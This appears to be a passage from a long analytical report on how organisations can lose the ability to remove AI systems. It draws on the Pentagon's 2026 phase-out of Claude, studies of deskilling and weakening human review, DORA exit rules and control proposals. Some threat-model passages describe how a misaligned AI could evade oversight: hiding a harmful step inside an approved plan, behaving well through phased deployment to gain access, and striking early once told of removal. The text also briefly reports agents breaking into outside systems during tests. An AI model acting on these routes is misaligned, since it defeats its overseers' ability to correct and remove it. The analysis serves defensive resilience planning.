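Sources date the designation differently because it happened in stages. Hegseth made the determination on 3 March, according to the appeals court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic received the letter on 4 March, and the Pentagon announced the decision on 5 March, as Fortune (2026) reported. Sources also disagree on the date of the removal memo. The district court gives 5 March, and CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* gives 6 March.

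The memo covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, as well as contractors' work for the Pentagon. Only the chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, could grant an exemption. She would consider one only for mission-critical work with no viable alternative, and the unit requesting it had to submit a plan to limit the risk.

Meanwhile, the military kept using Claude in its war with Iran. According to CBS News, Claude's main task was to find patterns in intelligence reports and summarise them faster than human analysts could. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, said the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day, with AI doing work that used to take days.

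On 12 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said "we can't just rip out Anthropic overnight" (The Bridge Chronicle, *Pentagon CTO Warns Anthropic's Claude AI Could 'Pollute' US Military Supply Chain*). Five days later Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that even starting to move the Iran operations to other products would take more than a month (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

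The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations in court. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company in one case on 27 August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The litigation had little direct effect on the removal, because even Lin's early injunction left the Pentagon free to change suppliers.

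### What removal cost

Most of the difficulty in removing Claude came from the approvals, software and habits that had built up around it. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimates that swapping one AI model for another on a classified network would take minutes, but that retraining the people who rely on the old model would take much longer.

Early in the phase-out, Reuters interviewed Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors for a report carried by Military Times. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Until it was certified, the replacement could not legally do the old system's work on a classified network.

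Palantir also had to put another model into its Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyze intelligence and choose targets, and rebuild parts of the system around it. Maven included many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In mid-March, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said the company's products were still running on Claude, according to Quartz.

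An official told Reuters that staff were now using tools such as Microsoft Excel to query large datasets, which Claude had previously done for them. This is the only part of the account in which anyone worked without AI. The staff could do this because they still remembered how, but they might not after a longer period of reliance.

Some staff also resisted the removal. Most complied because, as one official put it, "no one wants to end their career over this". But others delayed, and some were still building new automated workflows on Claude after the order to remove it. Developers didn't want to lose the agents they had made for searching through data. IT staff had only recently persuaded military users to trust AI.

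Delay also made sense for anyone who expected the order to be reversed. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping for a settlement before the deadline. Contractors had to choose between moving fully to a rival and removing Claude in a way that let them restore it quickly. These hopes had some basis. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth's determination, Michael was still emailing Anthropic about a contract and wrote that they were "very close". In April Trump said that Anthropic was "shaping up".

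Civilian agencies removed Claude much faster. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records that the government's personnel office blocked access on the day of Trump's order, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended it on 3 March, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of that week. Most of these agencies had presumably used Claude for less essential work, and the government-wide agreement to supply it dated only from August 2025. The health department examined how removing Claude would affect its work only after the order had gone out, telling staff on 2 March to "understand dependencies".

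### Forecasts and results

Trump said of Anthropic's technology that "we don't need it", and Hegseth promised a "seamless transition" within six months. Saunders's certification estimate suggested it would take a year or more. The transition ended up much closer to Hegseth's timetable. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) quotes Michael as saying on 10 September, about a week after the deadline, that about 90 percent of the work had moved off Claude and that Maven had moved months earlier. In October a spokesperson said the department had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

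The pessimists were wrong partly because the Pentagon changed its approval process. By May, newer AI suppliers said they could get onto secret and top-secret networks in less than three months, down from 18 months or longer, according to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*. So much of the difficulty of removing Claude came from a delay the Pentagon had imposed on itself.

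The faster process may have cut only paperwork, but it may also have cut testing. Reducing testing to save time would be a mistake if officials had removed the old model because of a hidden flaw, since they would then want to examine the new one more carefully than usual.

The evidence is less clear on whether the transition was seamless. Michael told reporters that it had "been great", that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and that Grok was far faster than both. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic and written the memo justifying the designation, so he had reason to be positive. In the Reuters report, a contractor complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The two accounts could both be accurate, because the rival models had about six months to improve between the contractor's complaint and Michael's remarks.

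Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official was complaining about GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, which lacked features such as access to email. Claude had never been on GenAI.mil, because the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out while negotiating over it, so the comparison doesn't measure what the Pentagon lost by removing Claude.

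The Pentagon differs in two ways from the invented department that never found it worthwhile to remove its AI system. Removing Claude got easier during the phase-out instead of harder, as approvals got faster and rival models improved. The Pentagon's leaders also didn't decide solely by comparing the drawbacks of removing Claude with those of keeping it. Lin concluded that they wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, while the appeals court accepted that they had a real security concern. Either way, they had a strong motive to go ahead whatever their staff thought. A committee with a worrying but ambiguous test result, like the one in AI 2027, would have a much weaker motive to act.

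The removal may also have been less complete than the October statement suggests. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a CNBC interview of 20 November in which Michael was asked if the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He answered, "Not for sort of war activities", and also ruled out supply-chain activities and the uses that Anthropic refused to allow, but he did not rule out other uses.

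Anthropic's Mythos model is a larger exception. It is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and the government kept discussing it with Anthropic after the ban. Lin cites news reports from April indicating that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy it. Michael called Mythos a "separate national security moment". It isn't clear whether the October statement covered the agency's use. But the government seems to have been firm about removing Anthropic's products where rivals could replace them, and more flexible elsewhere.

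### Leaving Anthropic without leaving AI

The Pentagon was able to remove Claude within about eight months because it had other AI models to use instead. The seven companies that signed up in May were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. This put the Pentagon in a much better position than the nawab of Awadh, who had no troops to replace the Company's.

The military's reliance on AI did not fall and probably grew. TAG24's *Pentagon snubs Anthropic as it secures classified AI deals with tech giants* reports that the May announcement presented the deals as part of building an "AI-first fighting force". By then more than 1.3 million people in the department had used GenAI.mil and had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in five months. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the platform on 31 August, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT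 join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. One official told Vincent in September that staff had to run a piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it into the office.

The Pentagon has shown that it can leave an AI vendor, which requires a competing product and permission to install it. To stop using AI altogether, it would need enough people with enough practice to do the work themselves. The only evidence on whether it has them comes from the staff who went back to Excel, and they were handling some data queries rather than a thousand potential targets a day.

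Michael described the Pentagon's mistake as relying on a single model, which is a sensible but incomplete lesson. Suppose each supplier's model has a 10 percent chance of a serious hidden flaw. With three suppliers whose flaws are unrelated, the chance that all three models are flawed is 0.1 percent (0.1³), so the Pentagon would almost always have a sound one to switch to. But the chance that at least one flawed model is in use rises from 10 percent to 27 percent (1 − 0.9³).

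The protection is much weaker if the flaws have a common cause. If half of each model's 10 percent risk comes from something all three share, the chance that all three are flawed is about 5 percent. Misalignment could easily be a shared flaw, because the leading companies train their models in broadly similar ways. Both OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2026 that their agents had broken into outside systems during tests.

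### Six reasons a system is hard to switch off

The essay *Can't we just unplug it?* grew out of a meeting at the British foreign ministry, where officials asked that question about dangerous AI. It examines what makes any system hard to switch off, whatever its motives, and calls this quality "un-unpluggability". Much of the technical work on off switches instead studies whether an AI would have a motive to resist. The essay lists six properties that contribute to un-unpluggability, any one of which can be enough.

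| Property | Why it makes removal hard | Claude at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | Influence grows faster than people can react | Hardly a factor, since adoption took almost two years |
| Imperceptibility | People notice the influence, or the harm, too late | Partly, since the Pentagon had to ask contractors how much they relied on Claude |
| Robustness | The system has no single point of failure | Partly, since Anthropic could not switch off the deployed copies |
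| Dependence | Removal damages other things that people value | The main obstacle |
| Defence | The system has weapons, hacking ability, propaganda or legal protection | Anthropic sued, but it also offered to help with the handover |
| Expansionism | The system copies itself or keeps growing | Not by itself, though staff went on building workflows with it |

The point about robustness complicates the case for a legal kill switch. According to the undisputed evidence in Lin's order, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. An order to Anthropic under the AI Kill Switch Act would have had no effect there unless the company had first built in a remote switch. But one of the main dangers named in Michael's memo was that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. A military customer will probably insist on holding the only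 switch, so removing the model would depend on that customer's willingness to use it.

The essay predicts that emotional dependence and misplaced concern for AI welfare will together create perhaps as much pressure against unplugging AI systems as economic dependence does. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o supports this. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, many because they had grown attached to GPT-4o's manner. OpenAI soon brought the model back for paying customers, then retired it from ChatGPT for good some months later.

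OpenAI gave GPT-4o's users a substitute in the same app from the first day, but many wanted the model they were used to, regardless of the substitute's abilities. Some Pentagon staff felt much the same about Claude, but they could only comply slowly, while ChatGPT's users could cancel their subscriptions. Attachment seems to matter most when the attached people are the customers. In both cases it delayed the removal without preventing it, though neither organisation was trying to remove AI altogether.

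According to the essay, companies competing for customers want their products to be robust, quick to spread and hard to do without. Imperceptibility, defence and expansionism would mostly benefit the system itself, and are more likely to come from an AI that understands its own situation. Claude showed almost none of these last three properties at the Pentagon. It did not hide its role, argue to be kept or copy itself, and its maker repeatedly offered to help remove it.

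The eight months are therefore closer to a minimum for the planned removal of a system this embedded, although in an emergency the Pentagon would presumably have moved faster and accepted more disruption. A misaligned AI in Claude's position would also have learned in February that it was going to be removed and kept its access to classified systems for months afterwards, giving it a reason to strike early and the time to do it.

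## Loss of human skill and review: evidence from clinics and programming

Falling back on work without AI requires skills like those of the Pentagon staff who returned to Excel, and relying on AI safely requires people to check its output closely enough to notice mistakes. Researchers have measured both the skills and the checking in medicine and programming. The evidence that people check less is fairly good, but the evidence that experienced people lose their skills rests mostly on one study.

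### Polish doctors before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of an endoscopist's skill is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studies four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. As part of a trial, the equipment automatically switched the AI on or off depending on the day, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The study compares 795 examinations from the three months before the centres introduced the AI with 648 examinations done without AI in the three months after.

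The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for this drop of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, though its true size is uncertain. The 19 doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that regular use of AI made the doctors less focused when they worked without it.

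But a before-and-after comparison also reflects anything else that changed at the time. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists. Their diagnostic examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the drop, but the reason for the examination was unknown for 37 percent of patients, so the adjustment may have missed other differences between the earlier and later patients. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest drops, as one would expect if those initial rates were high by chance.

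The detection rate on days with AI makes it more plausible that the patients changed. Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which this AI raised detection by about a fifth, so doctors who had lost no skill should have reached about 34 percent with it, but the doctors in the study reached 25.3 percent. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, the rate would be low both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that such trials exaggerate the benefit of AI, because using it makes doctors worse on the days without it. That could explain the gap between days with and without AI, but not why doctors using AI did no better than they had before it was introduced.

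### Later studies of endoscopists

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. Among the six experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across was 28.3 percent before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent. Neither group did significantly worse afterwards than before.

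Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, doctors could regain their ability to work without it, but a hospital would still have to get through the first weeks of a shutdown.

However, the Norwegian study could have missed a loss of skill. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. Their results are also compatible with a fall of about 5 points. The less experienced doctors gained more than a year of practice during the study, which could hide a loss. Three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

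Other research also provides some evidence against lasting deskilling. Pedersen and colleagues discuss a three-year study by Okumura and others in which detection without AI did not decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this result a reassuring signal. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who learned with AI later did better on quality measures, though the study covered only six endoscopists. The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one.

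### Learning to program with an assistant

Experienced staff eventually retire, so fallback capacity also depends on new people learning the work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied this kind of learning in 52 programmers, who had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a code library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

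Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), the company's summary of the study, reports that the group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67 percent. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could be chance. The gap in scores was widest on debugging, the skill of finding and explaining faults in code, which people need to check an AI's work. The median participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and so got more practice at fixing them.

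Scores in the AI group varied greatly with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
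| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Got the code first, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who used the AI to understand the code learned about as much as people who had no AI. But they chose their own approach, so they might have learned more anyway. The highest score also comes from only two participants.

The main result is more convincing than the Polish one because participants were randomly assigned, but it is also much narrower. The quiz tested knowledge of one library minutes after people had used it, and the 17-point gap might close with a little more practice. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to have a larger effect than a chat assistant because they need less human involvement.

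In the first two trial runs for this experiment, 25 to 35 percent of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. METR had similar trouble when it tried to repeat an earlier experiment on how much AI speeds up experienced programmers. It recruited 57 developers and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of their tasks. More people than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden.

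METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably deterred some people. These developers had a median of ten years' experience, so even those who refused to work without AI could presumably still program by hand. But performance without AI is getting harder to measure as it becomes more important to know.

### Automatic approval and interruptions

Reviewing an AI's work is also a skill, and Anthropic has published data on how people review what Claude Code does. At the time, the tool asked for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file, but users could let it approve its own actions. According to the AI news site The Decoder, new users allowed this for the whole session about 20 percent of the time. After roughly 750 sessions, the figure was more than 40 percent.

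Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often than new users, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent, according to the Anthropic report reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). A turn is the work Claude does in response to one message. The longest turns nearly doubled in length within three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*.

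Anthropic interprets the figures to mean that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch for problems and step in when needed. The Decoder is more sceptical, noting that these users give the AI much more freedom without intervening much more often. The figures fit both views. Users who have turned off approval requests have to interrupt a bad action they could previously have refused when asked, so interruptions should rise even if people are no more watchful. Some of the change may also come from users adjusting the default settings to suit themselves.

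A better test is to give people a known mistake and see if they catch it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a test, which the company paid for that year. In it, 1,053 professional testers worked on a coding project and approved or refused the AI's commands. Once in each session, the researchers replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

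Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish this because it was replacing most of these requests with an automated check. The testers also had little to lose, since the project wasn't theirs, which makes the low overall rate less surprising but does not explain why they got worse during a session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of requests to carry out a single action. That alone proves little, because most commands are safe. But they reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests that they supervise plans fairly actively but check individual commands only weakly. A misaligned AI could exploit this by proposing a sensible plan and hiding the harmful part in one of the steps.

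### Twice as many code changes

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, provide the best evidence against a simple story of decline. They followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 to double output with AI within a year. Output meant the number of accepted *pull requests*, or proposed code changes, per engineer. The company reached the goal in ten months, by which time AI was writing about 90 percent of the changes.

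| Measure | Before the goal | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and AI-written changes did not seem to lead to extra bug fixes in the following two weeks. AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, and they received slightly more comments.

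There was too much code for reviewers to keep up with, as the number of changes roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The typical reviewer kept writing comments on about three changes a month and approved twice as many others without comment. The number of changes with written comments rose by about two-thirds, but the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

He and colleagues warn that reversals and quick fixes are crude measures of quality because they miss unnoticed faults and code that works but is hard to maintain. The company was also unusually well placed to benefit, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. Still, if less human review had caused a sudden collapse in quality, these measures should have picked up some of it. Automated reviewers may have caught much of what humans would have, although an AI reviewer may share blind spots with the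 AI that wrote the code.

The pattern in public AI research code is similar but less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects from 224 organisations. Humans reviewed about 80 percent of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for changes with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among what the paper calls fleet operators, presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell below 30 percent, but their rate was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before such agents were in use.

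### Why ordinary figures miss the loss

Organisations usually measure how well people and AI do together, which can improve while human checking gets worse. Suppose an AI makes a serious mistake in 5 percent of its tasks and reviewers catch 60 percent of the mistakes. The other 40 percent get through, so 2 percent of tasks go wrong. A few years later, a better AI makes serious mistakes in 1 percent of tasks, but the reviewers have stopped looking closely and catch only 10 percent of them. The organisation reports better results because only 0.9 percent of tasks now go wrong.

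If a faulty update then raises the AI's error rate back to 5 percent, 4.5 percent of tasks will go wrong, more than twice the share at the start. A misaligned AI could do more harm, because it could choose when to make its mistakes.

Measures of output can miss a decline in skill or review. The software company measured success by counting accepted changes, which captured the faster output but not the decline in review. Everyone in Shen and Tamkin's AI group finished both programming tasks, while 4 of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. Judged only by finished work, the AI group did better, even though it learned less.

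A Polish clinic that compared its days with AI to its days without would have seen AI raise detection by about 3 percentage points. It could have seen the possible loss of skill only by comparing against the period before AI, and even then a single clinic would probably have missed it. With about 200 examinations per quarter, the detection rate has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so a three-sigma control chart would have had roughly a one in eight chance of flagging a 6-point fall in any one quarter. The researchers needed data from four centres to find it, and published their results more than three years after the period they studied.

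These losses can in principle be detected. Someone could have added up the clinics' figures sooner, and the software company could have set a minimum for human review. But an alarm triggered only by bad outcomes will not go off as long as the AI performs well.

### How much work people could still do

An organisation can estimate its fallback capacity by dividing the work its staff could do without AI by the work it now needs done. At He and colleagues' company, developers averaged 21 changes a month before the goal and 44 in April 2026. If they lost AI and went back to their old pace, they could do about 48 percent of their current work. If lack of practice also slowed them by a fifth, the figure would be 38 percent.

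The invented benefits office described earlier would be worse off, because by year 5 its 400 remaining caseworkers could decide only 20 percent of the claims, even if they worked as fast as ever. In both examples, most of the lost capacity comes from a heavier workload or a smaller staff, and much less from fading skill. This makes most of the loss easier to measure, because an organisation can simply count its staff and workload, but has to have people work without AI to find out how well they do it.

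A low figure is more serious for some kinds of work than for others. A software company could probably survive a return to its 2025 pace, but a benefits office could not leave 80 percent of its claims undecided. The figure also matters less if the organisation can switch to another AI, as the Pentagon did.

These findings fall far short of a society-wide loss of control. Even on the worst reading of the Polish study, the doctors still detected adenomas at almost four-fifths of their earlier rate and could have run their clinics without AI the next day. Shen and Tamkin's participants failed to learn details they could have looked up. People would lose control this way only if similar losses built up in many essential fields at once and lasted longer than retraining takes. None of these studies tests whether this could happen, and none involves an AI that resists removal.

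Programming may be the most worrying case, because people lose knowledge of the system itself as well as skill. The software company's code grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines between 2024 and 2026, and no human reviewed some of the new changes. A doctor who is out of practice can recover by doing more examinations, but if nobody ever understood a piece of code, someone would have to work it out from scratch, possibly during an emergency. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes measuring how well people understand such code before they need that understanding.

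## Exit plans, scheduled tests and other defences that need no alarm

Some defences against dependence apply on a fixed date, or before an organisation signs a contract, however well the AI is behaving. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, includes rules of this kind for banks, insurers and other financial firms that rely on outside technology suppliers. It is mainly a response to outages and cyberattacks, but the same duties apply when a bank rents an AI model from another company, because the bank is buying a technology service.

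### What DORA requires

DORA's strictest rules concern "critical or important" functions, roughly those whose failure would seriously harm a firm's finances or its service to customers. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, contains five duties that bear on dependence:

| Duty | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| Supplier register | List all its contracts for technology services, report on new ones at least once a year, and tell its regulator when a function has become critical |
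| Concentration check | Consider before signing whether the supplier would be hard to replace, or already does other critical work for the firm |
| Exit plan | Work out how to move a critical service to another supplier or in-house without disrupting business, and test the plan |
| Contract terms | Secure the right to leave, and a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing any critical service |
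| Security testing | If its regulator selects it, let testers attack its live systems, normally at least every three years |

The duty to report that a function has become critical is especially useful against slow entrenchment, because it applies when a system's role grows, even if nothing has gone wrong. Under a similar rule, the invented benefits office would have had to report at some point in its five years, though its officials would have had strong reasons to delay.

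The concentration check is weaker, because DORA requires a firm to weigh the costs and benefits of using several suppliers but doesn't limit how much work it can give to one. The security tests show whether an attacker can break in, but reveal little about whether the firm could manage without the supplier. The exit plan is supposed to cover that, but the law requires only "sufficient" testing and periodic review, so some firms may just talk the plan through in a meeting.

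The transition period could be a problem if a bank is leaving an AI supplier because the model may be misaligned. Several more months of service would give the suspect system time to act, as the Pentagon's slow removal of Claude could have done. A transition period makes sense when a supplier is going bankrupt or has raised its prices, but banks also need a plan for stopping an AI system the same day.

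### Nineteen critical suppliers

Regulators collect the registers, so they can see how many banks rely on the same company, which a bank can't learn from its own contracts. On 18 November 2025 the EU's three financial supervisory authorities published a list of suppliers they consider critical to the whole sector. They had first assessed the suppliers with national regulators and given those they judged critical a chance to object, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025).

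The list has 19 companies, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). The authorities considered how much damage a large failure at a supplier would do, how important its customers are, how much critical functions rely on it, and how hard it would be to replace. These criteria can be applied without an incident, and they are much closer to a measure of entrenchment than the AI Act's count of business users. The authorities now oversee these companies directly and examine, among other things, whether customers can move their data and applications elsewhere.

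As far as the published descriptions show, regulators have applied this to AI suppliers only indirectly. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, alongside data-centre operators, telecoms providers and financial technology firms. The big cloud companies also sell access to AI models, so their overseers could examine that business. DORA also counts reliance through subcontractors, so a developer whose model reaches many banks through a cloud platform could be added to the list, which the authorities update every year. But the authorities cannot designate a company that supplies only its own group, so this part of DORA would not cover an AI system that a bank builds for itself.

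### Whether the exit plans would work

The best figures on exit come from banks' own ratings of their contracts for critical outsourced services, published by the European Central Bank's supervisory arm (ECB Banking Supervision, 2025). For 2023, banks rated 73.7 percent of these contracts as difficult to move to another supplier and 8.6 percent as impossible. Arthur Cox's *A Practitioner's Guide to IT Outsourcing* adds that 95 percent of these hard-to-replace contracts would also be difficult or impossible to bring back in-house. Banks therefore considered nearly four-fifths of critical contracts (0.82 × 0.95) difficult or impossible both to move to another supplier and to bring back in-house.

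These ratings predate DORA, and "difficult" could mean anything from an expensive month to a ruinous year. More recent evidence is mixed:

- Shortly before DORA applied, A-Team Insight reported a survey in which only a fifth of professionals said their firms had near-complete coverage by "stressed" exit plans, which deal with a supplier's sudden failure.
- Deloitte's *DORA European Survey* (2026) found that firms were well advanced on managing incidents but further behind on testing and supplier risk. The sample was 50 firms in 13 countries, according to Deloitte's *European survey on DORA*.
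- KPMG's *DORA Implementation Survey* (2026) found exit strategies under pressure to change, and testing that was neither intensive nor frequent enough.
- EY's *Ready for the next DORA audit?* reports significant gaps in early audits, but also that supervisors are starting to test resilience in practice instead of just reading policies.

Deloitte, KPMG and EY sell help with compliance, so they have an interest in finding gaps. But their findings fit the banks' own ratings. DORA has made dependence much easier for regulators to see, but nobody has shown that a typical large bank could leave its main technology supplier on schedule. The Pentagon's removal of Claude, as a real exit, is better evidence that exit is possible.

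### Measuring and limiting AI's role

Unlike DORA, which covers one industry, the proposals in *Gradual Disempowerment* cover a whole society. Some would provide a visible warning sign even without an incident. Kulveit and colleagues would track AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much money AI spends without supervision. They would also track how complex new laws are, as a clue to whether people can still follow them.

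Measurement is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the use of AI. But Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet know how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces them, or where the tipping points are. Companies could also distort the figures by having a manager sign whatever the AI decides, so that every decision still counts as human.

They also propose limits, such as compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on AI owning assets, and taxes on AI revenue that would pay for human participation in key sectors. They acknowledge that the more value a limit sacrifices, the more companies gain by getting around it, and that a country that acts alone may fall behind. They expect such limits to serve "mostly as stopgaps". They suggest longer-term measures too: faster democratic processes, AI delegates that represent people's interests, and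 research on keeping whole systems of people and AI responsive to human values. The delegates would work only if people could trust them, so this idea has the same weakness as Greenblatt's argument about honest AI advisers.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) offer something narrower in the *Loss of Control Playbook*, from the safety lab Apollo Research. They would limit three things:

- **Deployment context**, the setting and the task together. Transcribing old military documents is low-stakes, while choosing military targets is not.
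- **Affordances**, the resources an AI can use to affect the world, such as email or a cloud account.
- **Permissions**, what the AI may do with those resources. An AI with access to a social media site might have permission to read posts but not to publish them.

An organisation would ask whether the task needs each affordance or permission, then ask again at set intervals. This puts the threshold at deployment, when it is still easy to say no. The organisation can also do this without knowing what the model is capable of, which is a big advantage now that developers have difficulty measuring the strongest models with their tests.

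An AI with fewer permissions is less useful because it can do less. Stix and colleagues expect economic and military competition to weaken the limits, and advanced AI systems to persuade people to relax them. They argue that society will eventually reach a "state of vulnerability", in which some AI has enough access and ability to cause a catastrophe if it is misaligned or malfunctions. They think most paths from there lead to a loss of control, because nobody can guarantee that a system will never malfunction.

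That conclusion is too strong. A 1 percent chance of disaster each year adds up to about 63 percent over a century, but a 0.01 percent chance adds up to only about 1 percent. The failure rate therefore matters a great deal, and Stix and colleagues do not estimate it. They also exclude gradual human disempowerment from their scope, although their limits on permissions would probably slow it.

### Reversibility before efficiency

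Cybersecurity agencies have given similar advice in more practical detail. On 1 May, CISA (2026), the NSA and partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued guidance on AI agents. The full text, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also tells organisations to plan for unexpected behaviour by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

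One of its invented examples could easily be a case of entrenchment. An organisation gives a purchasing agent access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only at the start. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. A misaligned purchasing agent would have the same access without an attacker.

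The guidance is mostly meant to protect people's ability to respond. Organisations should keep earlier versions of an agent so they can roll back, design systems that still partly work when something fails, and give agents credentials that expire when a job ends. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges or edit the logs. People should decide which actions need human approval, based partly on how hard each would be to undo.

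Restricting agents to low-risk tasks gives up many of their most valuable uses, so organisations will be tempted to stretch the definition of "low-risk". The NSA, a co-author, belongs to the department that had just used Claude to analyse intelligence in a war. Returning to an earlier version also does not bring back the people who used to do the work.

The guidance also recommends phased deployment, in which an agent starts with little access and gets more as it performs well. This makes sense for ordinary software faults, which tend to show up early. But a patient misaligned AI would behave well at every stage and keep gaining access, as Christiano's influence-seekers do. Phased deployment therefore needs a final stage with a limit on access that good behaviour alone can't raise.

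### Days without AI

An organisation can test its response directly with an AI-free drill, in which it switches off its AI for a set time, has its staff do the work, and records how much they finish. Other industries run evacuations and power-failure tests for much the same reason. Little direct evidence exists on AI-free drills. The closest comparison may be banks' "dry runs" of their recovery plans, which set out how they would survive a financial crisis. The European Banking Authority found that dry runs make the plans more credible and help staff understand them.

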